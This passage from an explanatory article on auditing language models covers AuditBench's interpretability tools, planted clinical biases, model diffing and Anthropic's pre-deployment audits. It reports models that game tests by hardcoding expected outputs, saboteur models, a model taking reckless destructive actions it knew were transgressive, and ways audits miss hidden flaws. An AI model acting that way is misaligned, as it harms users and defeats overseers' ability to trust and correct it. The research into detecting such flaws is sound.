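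AuditBench tests only one, rather restrictive way of using an SAE. The agent could not choose which prompts to run through the tool, so it could not, for instance, compare the features active when the user claims to work at Anthropic with those active when the user does not. That comparison might have exposed the favouritism, which none of the white-box tools helped with. The SAE also came from the original Llama, so it may have had no feature for what later training added.

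The success rates also leave out false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised if nine of its ten predictions were wrong. A person would have to check the predictions, and at half an hour each, ten would take five hours. An auditor would then find one planted behaviour for every 14 hours of checking with the plain agent, and one for every 8.6 hours with the best tool.

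### Evidence that agents do not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without the agent. They asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools provided good evidence but did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often ignore useful tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could set the opening words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Automatic batches help because they don't depend on the agent to think of good inputs or to keep trying.

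Noisy output can also distract an agent from tests that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them. Agents with summaries found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60 for plain chat. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have.

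Recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than working out the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Agents also misinterpreted evidence in plain text. Petri's summaries directly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

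A human reviewer could fail in the same way, since a feature named after programming formats looks harmless in a model that writes code. A tool could narrow the gap by generating a batch of test prompts for each suspicious theme, much as the successful prompting tools do. More capable agents may need less of this help. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues chose it, so a current agent might do better with the same readouts.

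### Biases planted in clinical models

A later study gave the auditor more help. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients.

An agent running on Gemma 4 31B first saw ten answers that showed the bias. It then had 15 turns to question the model and could use a white-box tool in two of them. The choices were SAE features, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words at many layers. Wang and colleagues had the SAE features renamed using clinical texts, since names based on general text might not fit medicine. A language model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The researchers audited 163 models three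 times each.

The agent recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three tools helped with race, so the SAE was useful on the bias that was easiest to find anyway. With age, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. The task was also easier than a real audit because the agent started with ten biased answers and had to explain the pattern in them. A hospital would first have to notice that something was wrong.

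The agent's success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. When a model writes "because the patient is Asian", reading its reasoning is enough to find the bias. Feature readouts would be most valuable for biases that never appear in the text.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers know the right answer only for planted flaws, but the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A flaw that developed from millions of varied examples may be spread more widely and be harder to find.

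The traces help prompting tools too. Models trained on documents had learned about their own behaviour from text, and having them continue raw text revealed it in more than 80% of runs. The same tool was much less useful for models trained on conversations. Where the researchers had also used KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A natural flaw is unlikely to come with 40,000 documents that describe it, so the 58.0% for the best tool is probably too optimistic. But a model that flatters people because they rewarded flattery hasn't been specifically trained to deny it, so asking it directly might work better than it did here.

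Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models from an earlier collection and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. When they retrained the models with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that regained the most general ability. Conclusions about a tool can therefore depend on how carefully the test models were trained.

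One remedy is to mix the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

The model has the full bias at q = 1 and none at q = 0. In one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the style of the written reasoning moved back towards the original. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. How natural a model was had no consistent relationship with how easy it was to audit. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with better medical accuracy. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and they don't provide a factor for correcting the results of other studies.

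AuditBench also contained an unintended flaw. Some of the models trained with KTO continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. A language model found this while scanning 11,060 audit transcripts, and the researchers traced it to a mistake in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The scan also flagged other oddities, but these almost never recurred in about 17,000 further attempts. Automated reading was enough to find the KTO flaw because it was plainly visible in the text.

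### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer usually has the model from before the latest round of training. If reviewers have already examined that version, they could in principle look only at the features that have changed. Both entries that identified all four secret triggers in the image competition relied on a similar comparison with a clean network.

Batra and colleagues compared language models with versions that had learned to process images. They started from an SAE for the original model and continued training it on the new model's activations, so that feature 500 in one dictionary should still correspond to feature 500 in the other. They then computed the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions. They counted a feature as changed if its similarity was in the lowest quarter and it was active on questions about images.

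For PaliGemma 2, a model from Google, this left about 20% of some 416,000 features. At 45 seconds each, one person would need about 1,040 hours to review them, compared with 5,200 hours for the whole dictionary. Batra and colleagues then kept only the changed features that also responded more to questions about spatial position than to general ones, which left about 1,400, or 17.5 hours of work. This second filter removed a larger share of the features than the first, but it required the researchers to specify what they were looking for. A reviewer checking for any unwanted tendency introduced by the new training would still have to review about 83,000 features.

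The lowest quarter by similarity contains the same number of features whether training has changed the model a lot or hardly at all, so the length of the list doesn't measure the change. A reviewer could use a fixed similarity threshold instead, but would have to find out how far feature directions drift when an SAE is simply trained for longer on the same model.

The shortlists contained features that affect the model's accuracy. Removing single spatial features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on spatial questions by about 7% to 31% and changed accuracy on general questions by no more than 1%. Batra and colleagues tested each feature on questions chosen from those that activated it most, so the effect would be smaller on spatial questions in general.

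A simpler comparison, which needs no SAE, is to run unrelated web texts through both versions of the model, average the difference in their activations over the first few tokens, and translate the result into words. Wang and colleagues used this to check how easily the learned behaviors in their test models could be detected. It worked to some extent on models that had learned a quirk about baking cakes from synthetic documents, where a noticeable share of the words concerned the quirk. For the clinical models trained without added chat data, almost none of the words concerned the bias, so a reviewer who relied on this comparison would have approved a model that gives Asian patients lower doses.

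### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic writes that it experimented with SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another) as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of its methods, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered for a given output. These features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Using gradients goes further than AuditBench, which ranked features by activation.

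In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. The company writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A transcript might not reveal this awareness, since the model need not mention it. But if the analyses rest on named features, the conclusion depends heavily on the names. A feature called "guilt and shame" could respond to any text about wrongdoing, including a plain description of it, and automatically generated names are often too broad.

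None of this has replaced watching what the models do. Anthropic gave a team from alignment, interpretability and security 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before allowing it to work as an agent inside the company. *Section 4a*, another unofficial summary of the card, says that the team ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. The team missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

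Anthropic has also tested its audit on models trained to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two sound models. Unlike AuditBench, this test could reveal false alarms. But the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, and three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44% by the Wilson formula.

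Language models now do much of the reading in such assessments, which brings back the problem of shared misunderstandings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators for that model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. As with feature names, people can check for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the evaluators cleared. But a sample of 300 could miss a model's bias towards one company's employees, because those users might appear in far fewer than one conversation in a hundred.
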